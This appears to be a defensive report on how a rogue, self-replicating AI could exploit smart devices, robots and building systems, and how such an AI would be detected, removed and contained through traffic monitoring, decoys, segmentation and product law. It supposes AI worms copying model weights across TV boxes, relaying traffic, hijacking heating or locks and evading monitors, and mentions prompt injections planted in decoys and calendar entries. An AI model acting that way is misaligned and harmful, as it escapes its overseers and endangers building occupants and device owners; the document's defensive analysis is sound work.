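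Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't precisely measure how much Claude helped. The volunteers also used Claude every day at work, so losing it may have slowed them down more than it would other people.

Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks in June 2026 with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, and no human team. On the four tasks that both teams had completed, the times were:

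| | Total time for four tasks |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, average of three trials | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. Opus 4.7 moved the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the start, but still had too little control to fetch it.

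A researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, gave the first instruction and approved the model's commands. The test therefore measured how quickly a model can learn to use a robot it already has access to. A rogue AI would first have to get that access, perhaps by exploiting the Unitree flaws described earlier.

### Steering a robot and balancing one

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models on simulated and real robots, including the Unitree Go2 from Project Fetch. The results depended heavily on the method of control. Models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints directly, and none got a simulated G1 humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position.

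Speed is part of the reason. Keeping a legged robot balanced in real time takes about 83 corrections a second, but the models produced only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore had to pause the simulation while each model computed its next move.

But an agent wouldn't normally have to balance the robot, because walking software is widely available for commercial four-legged robots. The agent only has to send commands such as "forward" or "turn left". With this help, the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 across 11 navigation tasks. It could find its way through simple surroundings, but models still failed at tasks that required a reliable memory of where things were.

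A test with drones had similar results. Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* divided the job of finding and following a person in an office into five parts and compared 15 models with software that people and AI had written together. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that software on four parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three when averaged over all ten runs. With a real drone, the model followed a person well but flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

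These are large models that run in data centres. A model small enough to run on the robot would probably perform worse, possibly in dangerous ways. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* finds that small open models navigate well but have trouble following the required command format and stopping at the right time. A rogue AI could avoid this problem by running a larger model elsewhere and using the robot as a relay or instrument.

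Buildings are much easier to control in this respect because they change slowly. A room takes many minutes to warm up, so an agent has time to read the temperature, change the setpoint and check the result. Even the 15 TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's study could change a setting about seven times an hour. The hard part would be understanding the building well enough to predict what a change will do.

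### Nuisance, damage and danger to life

An effect is a nuisance if someone can easily reverse it and little is lost in the meantime. Costly damage includes spoiled goods, broken equipment and lost business. A wrong command usually endangers life only when combined with another factor, such as a frail person, extreme weather or nobody around to help.

| What the agent does | Likely result | What could make it dangerous | What limits it |
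|---|---|---|---|
| Switches lights or blinds | nuisance | someone on the stairs in the dark | wall switches |
| Turns home heating on or off | nuisance or a higher bill | severe cold or a frail resident | boiler cut-outs, manual controls |
| Unlocks a door | theft, if somebody comes | a violent intruder | PINs, mechanical bolts |
| Keeps a door locked | nuisance | a fire | inside handles, automatic release |
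| Stops data-centre cooling | costly damage | an emergency service with no backup | spare cooling, automatic shutdown |
| Stops hospital cooling or ventilation | postponed operations | patients who can't be moved | manual operation, staff on site |
| Drives a robot around | nuisance or breakages | a heavy robot near people or stairs | power switch, battery life |

A hard-wired safety cut-out is a switch in a machine's own power or fuel circuit. If a boiler gets too hot, the switch opens and the burner stops. The switch isn't on the network, so no message can close it again. A relief valve, also off the network, protects against excess pressure. An agent that turned on the boiler in the Tel Aviv apartment could therefore waste energy but would be very unlikely to make the boiler explode.

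Cut-outs stop a machine from doing too much, but they can't restart one that someone has turned off, so they don't protect against a loss of heating, cooling or ventilation. That protection has to come from spare equipment, manual controls and people who know how to use them. For example, manual control helped to restore the heating in the Finnish apartment buildings.

Hospitals have the most to lose. A loss of heating or cooling could compromise sterile areas, disrupt operating rooms and endanger vulnerable patients, according to TechNadu's *Widespread Building Management System Flaws Exposed*. The harm would often come from delays, as staff postponed operations and moved patients. TechNadu mentions a 2024 cyberattack on Britain's National Health Service that contributed to one patient's death. The attack disrupted blood tests rather than a building, but it shows that a computer failure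 can contribute to a death without damaging any equipment. Hospitals have on-site engineers and plans for equipment failures, which should work much the same whether the cause is a broken pump or an AI.

Data centre staff would have less time to react. Suppose a server room contains 500 cubic metres of air, or about 600 kg, and its computers use 100 kilowatts. Warming that air by 1 °C takes about 600 kilojoules, which the computers give off in six seconds. If the cooling stopped, the real rise would be much slower because racks, walls and floors absorb a lot of heat, but staff might have only minutes to restart it. Servers slow down and then switch off to prevent heat damage, so the usual result would be an expensive interruption, with some risk to people if an essential service had no backup elsewhere. Factories that make batteries or semiconductors could also lose money quickly, because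 their products need steady temperature, pressure and humidity.

A rogue AI that unlocked a door would need a human partner or a robot to take advantage of it, whereas a burglar with an AI assistant could walk in immediately. Trapping people inside could be more serious, but fire rules in many countries require doors on escape routes to open from the inside without a key, and electric locks on those doors commonly release when the fire alarm sounds or the power fails. Locks installed in breach of these rules are dangerous whether or not an AI is involved.

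In Project Fetch, the Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it hit anything. A Go2 weighs about 15 kg, so at that speed it had roughly 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, a thirtieth of Sabouri's figure for a heavier, faster robot. Grabbing the heavier robot would have been much riskier. A physical power switch is more dependable than a stop button in an app, which may not work if an intruder controls the robot's software.

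Most of these limits depend on someone being there. A technician can put one building into manual mode in an hour or so, but a contractor who looks after 200 buildings couldn't visit them all in one night. An agent that turned off the heating in all 200 during a cold spell could cause serious harm, even if the same command would only be a nuisance in a single building.

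## How would a rogue AI on these devices be noticed and removed?

A rogue AI model on a household device would be fairly easy to detect if somebody checked, because it would keep the processor busy for hours and might exchange data with other devices day and night. But few people check a TV box, and devices used as relays or instruments leave fainter signs. Cleaning one device is usually simple, but it is much harder to clean thousands. Seizing the control servers, a standard response to botnets, would do little against a model that runs entirely on the infected devices.

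### What each use would look like

A device that runs a model keeps its processor busy for as long as the agent is active, so it gets warm, and films or menus may stutter. The owner probably wouldn't notice the extra power use on the electricity bill. If a TV box uses an extra 5 watts around the clock, that adds 3.6 kilowatt-hours a month, or about a dollar at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour.

A BMS server is easier to check. Its work changes little from day to day, so a program that suddenly takes up 13 GB of memory, as the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 would, should stand out in IT monitoring tools. But facilities staff often look after this server, and the IT department may not be monitoring it.

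Devices that share a model also have to exchange data constantly. Arntz (2026) points out in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that large file transfers and sustained communication between devices could make replication easier to detect. The earlier estimate of 270 MB a day for each TV box averages only 25 kilobits per second, perhaps a fortieth of what a home camera uses to send video. The timing is more unusual than the volume, because each box would send a small packet to another box about every 2.6 seconds, day and night.

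Relaying traffic takes little processing power, so a device used as a relay doesn't get hot or slow. The main sign is a connection to an outside address that the device has never contacted before. This is easy to spot on a thermostat that normally contacts only its manufacturer, but hard to spot on a TV box that loads films, adverts and apps from hundreds of addresses. If strangers' traffic passes through a home, websites may also start blocking the family or asking them to prove that they are human.

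A rogue AI may not need to add software or connections to a device it uses as an instrument, so the sign is the command itself or its effect on the room. Classic BACnet leaves no audit trail, so staff may have to infer the commands from temperatures and energy use. If an agent acts through an AI assistant, the network traffic looks the same as when the owner asks for something, so the assistant's own log is the best evidence. *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, an analysis by the advisory firm Forrester, says organisations need to know which AI agents they have, which tools those agents can call and how they behave. It recommends disconnecting any agent that an organisation can't monitor in this way.

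| Use | Household | Building operator | Internet provider | Device maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | warm, slow device | high processor and memory use on a server | large transfers, steady traffic between homes | processor load and unknown software, if the device reports them |
| Relay | little, perhaps blocked websites | a controller contacting a new outside address | connections to known proxy or control servers | new programs, if the device reports them |
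| Instrument | lights or heating behaving oddly | unusual commands, alarms, temperatures | almost nothing | commands that pass through its cloud service |

An internet provider usually sees one address for a whole home, so it can't easily tell which device is responsible. It also can't see traffic between devices on the home's own network.

Device makers could often see more of what a device is doing than anyone else. For example, the Unitree G1 robot reports every five minutes how busy its computer is. Alias Robotics reasonably criticised these reports as a breach of privacy, but they might also reveal a hidden model. However, a manufacturer that ships TV boxes with a backdoor probably wouldn't help much.

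### Why a large download is weak evidence

The 9-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples takes up 4.5 GB, so transferring it at 20 megabits per second takes 30 minutes. The 119 GB weight file in the Palisade study would take over 13 hours at the same speed.

A 4K film streamed at 15 megabits per second uses 6.75 GB an hour. The smaller model is therefore equivalent to 40 minutes of film, a normal amount of data for a device built to show films. The larger model is equivalent to almost 18 hours, about what a family watching two and a half hours an evening streams in a week.

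The experts who told Live Science that such transfers would look suspicious were talking about monitored company networks, where the argument is stronger. A heating controller doesn't need to receive even 4.5 GB of data, and it lacks the storage to hold it.

The direction and destination of a device's traffic are better evidence of a rogue AI than the volume. Homes mostly download data, so a TV box uploading 4.5 GB to a stranger's address is unusual. A worm that sent its weights to each new device, one of the two options that Zhou and Freeman describe, would produce uploads like this. A worm that downloaded its weights from a public site would instead make the TV box connect to a library of AI models, which TV boxes rarely need to do.

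A security camera that sends video to the cloud at 1 megabit per second uploads nearly 11 GB a day, so interpreting network traffic requires knowing what kind of device sent it.

### Profiles of normal behaviour

The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2019, supplies that information. A device that supports MUD announces a web address when it joins a network. The router or another computer on the network uses that address to download the manufacturer's list of services that the device needs to contact. The list for a smart bulb might contain its hub and the manufacturer's update server. If the bulb then tries to contact any other server, the network can block the connection or raise an alert.

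This works best for devices with a single function. A TV box accepts new apps, and each app contacts different services, so an accurate list would be long and soon out of date. The manufacturer also has to write the list honestly. Videostrong, which Google accused of building a backdoor into its set-top boxes, could have included the backdoor's servers in its list.

For a device without a file, software can build a profile by recording the device's activity for a few weeks. But if the device is already infected, the profile will include the infection's activity as normal behavior.

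This method suits building networks because their traffic is repetitive. A server may request the same readings from a controller every minute for years. Monitoring software can raise an alert when a new device starts sending commands, when a device that normally only reads values begins to change them, or when a setpoint leaves its usual range. In the earlier meeting-room example, a hijacked camera sent the controller a setpoint of 30 °C. The software should detect both the unfamiliar sender and the unusual temperature. It would probably miss a change from 23 to 25 °C sent by the real server, since an operator might make the same change on a cold morning.

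Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), a security company's summary of Zhou and Freeman's study, lists the signs that defenders should monitor:

- large or unusual transfers of AI models
- unexpected communication between devices
- abnormal use of Android's debugging access
- software that nobody authorised
- inference that runs for a long time on a consumer device.

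The article also recommends decoys, quarantine for infected devices, and stronger default logins and firmware. It presents this advice alongside Anthropic's findings and doesn't make clear which parts came from Anthropic. The list is sensible either way, but the last sign is visible only from inside the device, so a household could check for it on a PC but not on most smart speakers.

Monitoring behaviour matters more for an AI worm than for an ordinary one. Antivirus programs often look for signatures, which are pieces of code known to belong to particular malware. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Self-Replicate Through IoT Devices* (2026), notes that an AI worm, unlike Mirai, could tailor its methods and code to each target. A signature from one infected device might therefore not match the next.

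A worm's model weights are likely to vary much less than its code. If it uses a public open-weight model, it has to store several gigabytes of weights, and anyone can download the same model and compare the files. There are currently few legitimate reasons for a TV box to hold a file like that, but this will change if manufacturers start including offline voice assistants.

### Decoy devices

A decoy, or honeypot, is a device or program that looks useful to an intruder but has no real function. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact it, so almost any contact inside a private network is worth investigating. Forrester and Red Code both suggest using decoys against AI worms.

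A few decoys can be enough to detect a worm. Suppose a building has 33 real machines, as many as the test network for the Toronto worm, and the owner adds three convincing decoys. A worm that chooses its targets at random has a 37% chance of contacting at least one decoy by its fifth target and a 92% chance by its twentieth. A worm that can recognise decoys would be less likely to contact one, while one that scans every address before choosing its targets would be more likely to.

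AI agents may be especially vulnerable to decoys because, unlike ordinary worms, they can be misled by the text they read. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built decoy services whose replies contained prompt injections, and these disrupted attacks by AI agents with over 95% effectiveness. Those agents used models from 2024, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

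A decoy can also capture evidence. Small models in Zhou and Freeman's study left notes for later copies, and an investigator who found such notes could read what the agent had tried and what had failed. Working this out from conventional malware can take a specialist days.

### How well does detection work?

In a laboratory test reported in *N-BaIoT*, Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues (2018) infected nine commercial devices, including cameras, doorbells and a thermostat, with Mirai and a similar botnet program. Their software, which had already learned each device's normal traffic, detected all the attacks, typically in a fraction of a second, with a false alarm rate of about 0.7%.

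A hidden language model would be harder to detect than Mirai, which scans the internet and floods targets with traffic. The TV boxes described above would each send only 25 kilobits per second. In real homes, visitors, new apps and software updates also change what is normal.

Software that checks ten household devices once an hour makes 240 checks a day. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.7%, it would raise about 1.7 false alarms a day, and most people would turn it off within a week.

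Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed in *Outside the Closed World* that researchers had developed many systems that learned to recognise abnormal traffic, but few organisations used them in everyday operation, partly because mistakes had such serious consequences. More recent experience isn't very encouraging either. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, and the Popa botnet relayed traffic through TV boxes for four years before researchers traced it to a company.

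Forrester says the Toronto worm would probably have been easy to detect in a real company because it moved slowly and lacked mature ways of hiding. Only 44% of the worm's attempts succeeded, and failed attempts tend to leave traces in logs. But Forrester warns that criminals would be willing to add ways of hiding that the worm's makers deliberately left out.

### The problem of false alarms

False alarms become a bigger problem when an internet provider monitors millions of homes. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 have a device that hosts a rogue AI, and its detector finds 90% of infected homes and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. It would flag 900 infected homes and about 10,000 clean ones.

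| | Homes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 1,000 | 900 |
| Clean | 9,999,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | about 10,900 |

Only about one alert in 12 is correct. Spending 15 minutes on every alert would take staff more than 2,700 hours, or 68 working weeks for one person. Disconnecting every flagged home immediately would cut off 10,000 customers because of false alerts.

A second check can remove most false alarms if it relies on different evidence. Suppose the provider tests the flagged homes for contact with known infected devices, and this test also finds 90% of real infections but has a false alarm rate of 1%. That leaves 810 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly nine in ten are correct. The gain is smaller if both tests make the same mistakes, for example if both flag homes that use an unusual but harmless video service.

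The original detector's alerts would also be much more reliable later in an outbreak. With a million infected homes, it would produce 900,000 correct alerts and 9,000 false ones. Alerts are least reliable early on, when few enough devices are infected to deal with easily. This is a good reason to use decoys, which produce far fewer false alarms.

### How much time would defenders have?

Small models are slow, which helps defenders. Red Code reports that Anthropic estimated that preparing devices for inference took 28 to 51 hours with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4.

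A mediocre detector that runs every day can be more useful than an excellent one that runs once a month. If a daily check has a 30% chance of finding an infected device, two checks would find it 51% of the time, and six checks, which fit into 150 hours, would find it 88% of the time.

Defenders can also stop an outbreak without finding every copy. In the earlier model, an outbreak that doubles every three days stops growing if it loses 23% of its devices a day. If it doubles every seven days, losing 10% a day is enough.

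Red Code doesn't say whether the preparation times are for one device or a whole group. If Gemma 4 needs at least 71 hours for each device and prepares them one at a time, a group of 15 TV boxes would take at least 44 days to set up another 15. Losing less than 2% of the boxes a day would then be enough to stop the growth. Owners might come close to that rate just by replacing or unplugging their boxes, though devices with malware in their factory software seem to stay infected for much longer.

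### Cleaning one device

Restarting a device clears its working memory, which removes a model stored only there and interrupts any group the device belonged to. If the weights are also in storage, the model may be running again within minutes.

A factory reset goes further and erases programs and files added since the device left the factory. But it usually leaves the operating system in place, so malware hidden there survives. To remove it, the owner has to replace the firmware with a clean copy from the manufacturer. An unbranded TV box may have no trustworthy copy, in which case the safest course is to throw the box away.

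None of these steps fixes the flaw that let the AI in. A box with open debugging access could be infected again as soon as it reconnects, perhaps by another device in the same home. It is therefore better to disconnect all the suspect devices, clean them and fix the flaw before reconnecting them.

The same applies in a building, where technicians might clean the server but overlook an infected gateway that lets the agent back in. They also need a clean copy of each controller's settings, stored somewhere an intruder can't reach. Recovery can take a long time when intruders have locked the equipment, as it did in the German office building whose KNX devices lost their settings.

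### Cleaning thousands of devices

Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, warned in The Guardian (quoted by Futurism) that a rogue AI could soon be impossible to stop because it could copy its weights to thousands of machines. Euronews (2026) makes the more modest point that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies exist elsewhere. How far Ladish is right depends on which removal methods require a central point.

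| Method | Needs a central point? | Effect on a model that runs on the devices |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers | yes | little or none |
| Cancelling access to a commercial model | yes | none |
| Blocking the addresses of control servers | yes | little or none |
| Disconnecting infected homes | no | isolates those copies |
| Court-ordered remote clean-up | usually | works only if officials have a way into the devices |
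| Updates from the manufacturer | no, apart from the maker's own servers | can remove copies and fix the flaw |
| Replacing firmware or discarding devices | no | removes those copies |

Seizing servers works when infected devices wait for orders from them, though the Kimwolf botnet was running again within about two months of a seizure. A self-sufficient model would not need a command server. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the Toronto team as saying that "no single point of control can be taken offline" to stop this kind of worm from spreading. This fairly describes a population in which every copy can run its own model, but not a network of relays.

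Arrests are also less useful against a self-directed AI, because it may have nobody behind it. When a person runs the attack, police can arrest them and obtain their passwords. According to Arntz, Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois considers people who use AI to improve their attacks a bigger current threat than AI systems going rogue. A hijacked TV box looks much the same on the network whether a person or an AI controls it, so the distinction matters more for removal than for detection.

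Courts can also authorise officials to clean other people's devices remotely. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a spying program, from about 4,258 American computers. PlugX had a built-in self-delete command, and investigators could send that command from an address the infected computers regularly contacted. A self-sufficient AI might not accept outside commands, in which case officials would have to enter each device through a security flaw, with some risk of breaking it. An American warrant also would not cover devices in other countries.

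Internet providers can still move an infected home to a restricted connection that allows little except security updates and a warning page. This would be particularly effective against models split across boxes in different homes. If each model ran on a group of 15 boxes in randomly chosen homes, and a provider serving 30% of the infected homes disconnected them all, only about 0.5% of the groups would keep every box. The remaining boxes could form new groups, but the agent would need spare boxes or a working copy elsewhere to organise them.

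Public model libraries can also intervene if a worm downloads its weights again for each new device. They can block those requests or at least record which addresses they come from. This would slow the worm, but it would not affect one that carried its own weights.

The devices often depend on central services even if the model does not. If a home hub or robot vacuum installs updates automatically and the malware hasn't disabled them, the manufacturer can remove the malware from every affected device and close the flaw it used within days, without owners doing anything. An established company could do this for a million hubs more easily than a provider could telephone a thousand customers. However, the cheap TV boxes that would be most useful as hosts are the least likely to have a manufacturer willing to do it.

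## How can the devices be isolated, and who has to secure them?

Owners can protect most devices by putting them on a separate network and allowing only the connections they need. A household can often do this for free, but the owner of a commercial building may need weeks just to find every connection. Product-security laws mainly apply to the manufacturers of new products, so owners have to do most of the work of securing equipment that is already installed.

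### Isolating one office building

Segmentation means dividing a network so that devices in one part can reach another part only where the owner allows it. If an office building has 150 computers and 50 building devices on one undivided network, any computer can contact any device, which makes 7,500 possible pairs. An intruder who takes over one employee's laptop can send BACnet commands to every controller. If the owner puts a firewall between the two groups and lets only the facilities manager's computer through, and only to the BMS server, just one of those pairs can still connect.

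The table lists connections that such a building might have.

| Connection | Action | Details |
|---|---|---|
| BMS server to controllers | watch | the building needs it, but nothing else should send commands |
| Office computers to BMS server | restrict | facilities manager's computer only |
| Visitor Wi-Fi to building devices | remove | nobody needs it |
| Heating contractor's remote login | restrict | open it only for agreed work |
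| Lift company's mobile modem | remove | it bypasses the firewall, so use the controlled login instead |
| Energy readings to a cloud service | restrict | only readings need to leave |
| Controllers to their manufacturer's cloud | remove or restrict | the manufacturer's servers only, if the controllers need them |
| Cameras and smart lights to controllers | remove | give them their own part of the network |
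| Fire alarm to doors and ventilation | watch | keep it working and test it after every change |

DIVD likewise advises owners to let only the BMS reach the controllers. The firewall in this example can't enforce that alone. A hijacked camera on the building side could still send commands to the controllers, so the cameras need a separate part of the network.

Drawings and contracts won't show every connection. Somebody has to look for modems in the plant rooms, ask each contractor how they connect, and record the network's traffic for a few weeks. Even careful staff will probably miss something on a large site. If they have a 1% chance of overlooking each of 100 connections, there is a 63% chance that at least one stays open.

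### Zones and conduits

ISA/IEC 62443, a family of international standards for industrial automation, provides a method for deciding where to divide a network. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs. The owner controls the connections between zones in groups called conduits. A building could have separate zones for its office computers, BMS server, controllers, cameras and fire safety equipment.

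The owner works out what an intruder could do in each zone and sets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and level 2 against deliberate attacks by people with simple tools and general skills. Level 3 protects against attackers who use sophisticated methods and know this type of system, and level 4 against those who also have extensive resources. AI makes the choice between levels 2 and 3 harder, and an owner who chose level 2 because few hackers understand BACnet should probably reconsider.

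In a small university test installation built by Marek and colleagues, each of the six sites has its own VLAN, a virtual network that lets one physical switch behave like several separate ones. The only way into each VLAN is through one BACnet router, and a firewall controls traffic between the sites and the central servers. The installation needed one firewall, one main switch and six routers for 27 BACnet devices.

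Most of the cost is therefore likely to be labour, because someone has to decide which connections to allow and update the rules whenever a contractor replaces equipment. Marek and colleagues point out that IT staff rarely help set up building systems, although the newer secure protocols also need certificates and software updates for as long as they are in use.

In February 2025, security experts looked for flaws in the same installation. They found that some devices had built-in passwords that owners can't change, and that some crashed when they received malformed BACnet messages. Until a manufacturer fixes such a flaw, the owner's main defence is to limit who can reach the device.

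The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers building automation and physical access control as well as factories. It recommends putting a buffer network, or "demilitarized zone", between the office network and the equipment, so that traffic never passes directly between them. For example, the BMS server could copy its readings to a second server in the buffer, where office staff can see them. The guide also recommends separate logins for the office network and the equipment, so that a stolen office password doesn't give access to the BMS.

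NIST began revising the guide in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026). It also has a separate project to write cybersecurity guidance for building owners, designers and manufacturers. Private owners don't have to follow the guide or the new guidance.

### Remote access and one-way links

Contractors sometimes need remote access, but rarely a permanent connection. In a controlled arrangement, the heating contractor asks for access and the facilities manager opens it for, say, two hours. The contractor signs in with a personal account and a code from a phone, and reaches an intermediate computer that connects only to the heating system. That computer records the session and closes it when the time is up.

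If the contractor needs two hours a month, the connection is open less than 0.3% of the time, and a stolen password is of little use for the rest of the month. Personal accounts also make it easy to cancel one person's access, as the Dutch supermarket should have done when its employee left.

The main drawback is inconvenience. If the heating fails at 3 a.m., somebody has to be awake to approve the repair. The arrangement fails if the contractor's own laptop is infected, because an intruder can use the approved session.

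If a building only needs to send readings out, its owner can install a one-way link, also called a data diode. In a typical design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so no signal can travel back along the fibre. An energy company can still receive the building's readings, but nobody can use the link to send a command into the building.

A firewall rule that allows only outgoing connections is weaker than a data diode. The server a device connects to can still reply, and malware often receives its commands in those replies. A data diode blocks the replies, but it also blocks remote repairs, software updates and confirmation that the readings arrived. Commercial models commonly cost thousands of dollars, so they make more sense for a hospital or data centre than for a small office.

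How well these measures work depends on how a rogue AI uses the devices. A relay needs traffic in both directions, so a one-way link makes a device useless as a relay. To control the equipment, an AI has to reach either the controllers or something that commands them. A model already running on the BMS server would be harder to stop, because it could still send valid commands to the building. But it would first have had to get several gigabytes of weights past the firewall, and it couldn't contact copies elsewhere.

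### How common is segmentation?

The available evidence mostly consists of counts of obvious failures, such as the internet-facing hosts that Censys found and the badly exposed BMS devices in Claroty's survey. A well-segmented building shouldn't appear in either count, but a building where every office laptop can reach the controllers may also look fine in an internet scan, so these counts miss much of the problem.

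Only a small share of the devices in Claroty's survey were badly exposed, but the rest were not necessarily properly isolated, since a device can be reachable without having a known exploited flaw. An owner can learn more from a simple test, such as having a technician check whether an ordinary office computer can contact a controller.

Experiments don't yet show how much segmentation would slow an AI worm, since the Toronto worm's test network had none.

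### Homes

Many home routers can run a second Wi-Fi network, usually for guests. Moving the smart devices to it costs nothing and keeps a hijacked camera from reaching the family's laptops. But a phone on the main network may then no longer find the speaker or printer, and people tend to undo the separation when this happens.

A guest network normally still has internet access, so an infected TV box on it could keep relaying strangers' traffic or exchanging data with other boxes running the same model. For an unbranded box, the dependable solution is not to connect it at all.

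Local control can make a flaw in a manufacturer's cloud, like the one in DJI's vacuums, much less dangerous. A hub such as the Home Assistant Green can run compatible lights and heating without the manufacturers' servers, so the owner can block those devices from the internet. But some products lose features or stop working offline, and a blocked device doesn't receive security updates, so the owner has to let it connect from time to time or install the updates by hand.

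A shared cloud account can defeat network separation. If the lock is on one network and the camera on another, but both use the same account, anyone with the password can control both. Similarly, if a contractor uses one account for 200 buildings, anyone who gets into it can reach the devices in all of them, however well each building separates its own network. Separate accounts and a second sign-in step reduce the risk, though they don't protect against a flaw in the cloud service itself.

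Some wireless links also bypass the router. Router rules don't affect ZigBee bulbs, for example, so the owner can only secure the bulbs' hub.

### Robots

A robot should also have its own network, with internet access only when it needs an update or an online feature. A separate network wouldn't have stopped the 2025 attack on Unitree's robots, which worked over Bluetooth, so owners should turn Bluetooth off after set-up if the robot lets them. If it doesn't, they can switch the robot off when nobody is using it. A rogue AI also can't run on the robot or relay traffic through it while it's off.

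A physical stop button cuts power to the motors. This works well on a robot vacuum, which stays where it is, but a legged robot may collapse. Stopping a 50 kg robot on the stairs could injure someone below, so people near a large robot need to know where the button is and where the robot might fall.

### Limiting an AI assistant

Segmentation doesn't help much if the owner has given an AI assistant permission to use the devices, because the assistant's commands arrive through an approved connection. The owner has to limit the permission instead. An assistant that reports energy use only needs to read values, and one that controls lamps doesn't need access to the front door lock. In Home Assistant, the owner can do this by giving an AI app only the tools for chosen devices and no administrator tools.

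The limits should be in the hub or controller, not only in the assistant's written instructions. A separate check could have rejected the garage-light command from Saxton's small model.

Fixed limits suit heating because people want it to run automatically. Suppose a controller accepts setpoints only between 18 and 24 °C and allows one change of 1 °C every half hour. A misled assistant would need two and a half hours to lower the setpoint from 24 to 18 °C, and could not set it any lower. The owner could allow larger changes after a confirmation.

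For locks and doors, confirmation should come through something the model can't control, such as a button on the wall or a message from separate software on the owner's phone. The request for confirmation should name the exact action, such as "unlock the back door". A general question such as "continue?" would have given little protection in the Gemini calendar study, where an ordinary remark triggered the planted command. Owners should also avoid typing a PIN into the conversation, where the model could read it.

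If an assistant asks for confirmation every time it changes a lamp, its owner will soon approve requests without reading them or permanently allow them all. It is better for the assistant to take harmless actions without asking and request confirmation only for the few that could let someone in, leave a room dangerously cold or start a machine.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main product rules in Europe and the United States differ greatly in what they cover.

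| Rule | Devices covered | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | most connected products, including building controllers | report attacks, and later design products securely and fix flaws | reporting since 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| UK product security regime | consumer connected products | no shared default passwords, a contact for flaw reports, a published update period | in force since 29 April 2024 |
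| US Cyber Trust Mark | consumer IoT products | none, because the label is voluntary | labels planned for 2027 |
| US Covered List | certain foreign-made products, including mobile robots | no new models without an exemption | robots added on 28 July 2026 |

The European law is the broadest. It applies to products that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network, according to *Cyber Resilience Act*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely and fix flaws during a support period that will normally last at least five years.

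Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are using. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting lists deadlines of 24 hours for an early warning and 72 hours for a full notification. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. If an AI worm doubled every three days, it would double about once before the full notification was due. But the 72 hours start only when the manufacturer learns of the attack, which could be long after it began.

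Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers must handle flaws only during a product's support period, but must keep reporting them afterwards, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. An owner could therefore have a controller with a flaw that the manufacturer must report but doesn't have to fix. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) overstates the duty when it describes manufacturers as responsible for handling flaws throughout a product's "full operational lifecycle".

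The UK regime, under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, is simpler. Its ban on shared default passwords addresses the weakness that Mirai exploited. Manufacturers must also publish how long they will supply security updates, but the law sets no minimum period. None of the regime's three requirements would detect malware in a TV box's factory software, and the regime doesn't cover controllers made for commercial buildings.

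### The American label and import restrictions

The US Cyber Trust Mark is meant to help buyers recognise secure products, but it has had a slow start. The government announced it in 2023. In June 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, paused it over the lead administrator's ties to China, as Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Seeking More Cyber Trust Mark Administrators* reports. That company, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, and in April 2026 the FCC (2026) chose the ioXt Alliance to replace it.

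On 27 October 2026 the FCC asked for comments on how to run the Cyber Trust Mark labelling programme for IoT devices. The law firm Wiley's *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* reports that the security requirements and testing methods still aren't settled. According to Geller (2026), in *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*, the FCC's questions also cover how to monitor products after sale and handle those that break the rules. These questions matter because a device that was secure when tested can become insecure a year later.

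Even a good label would miss the worst products, since a company that hides malware in its TV boxes is unlikely to apply for one. The label could still help if large retailers refused to sell unlabelled devices.

The FCC has been stricter about imports. In July it added foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, a register of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. New models on the list generally can't get the authorisation they need for sale in the United States (FCC, 2026). Shops can still sell models that the FCC authorised earlier, and people can keep using robots they own.

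The FCC restrictions apply to robots from every foreign country and leave existing models on sale, although Antipov described them as a ban on sales of Chinese humanoids. Ma (2026) reports in *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* that Unitree's main current products remain authorised. Robots with the flaws described earlier may therefore still be on sale, while a more secure successor could be barred.

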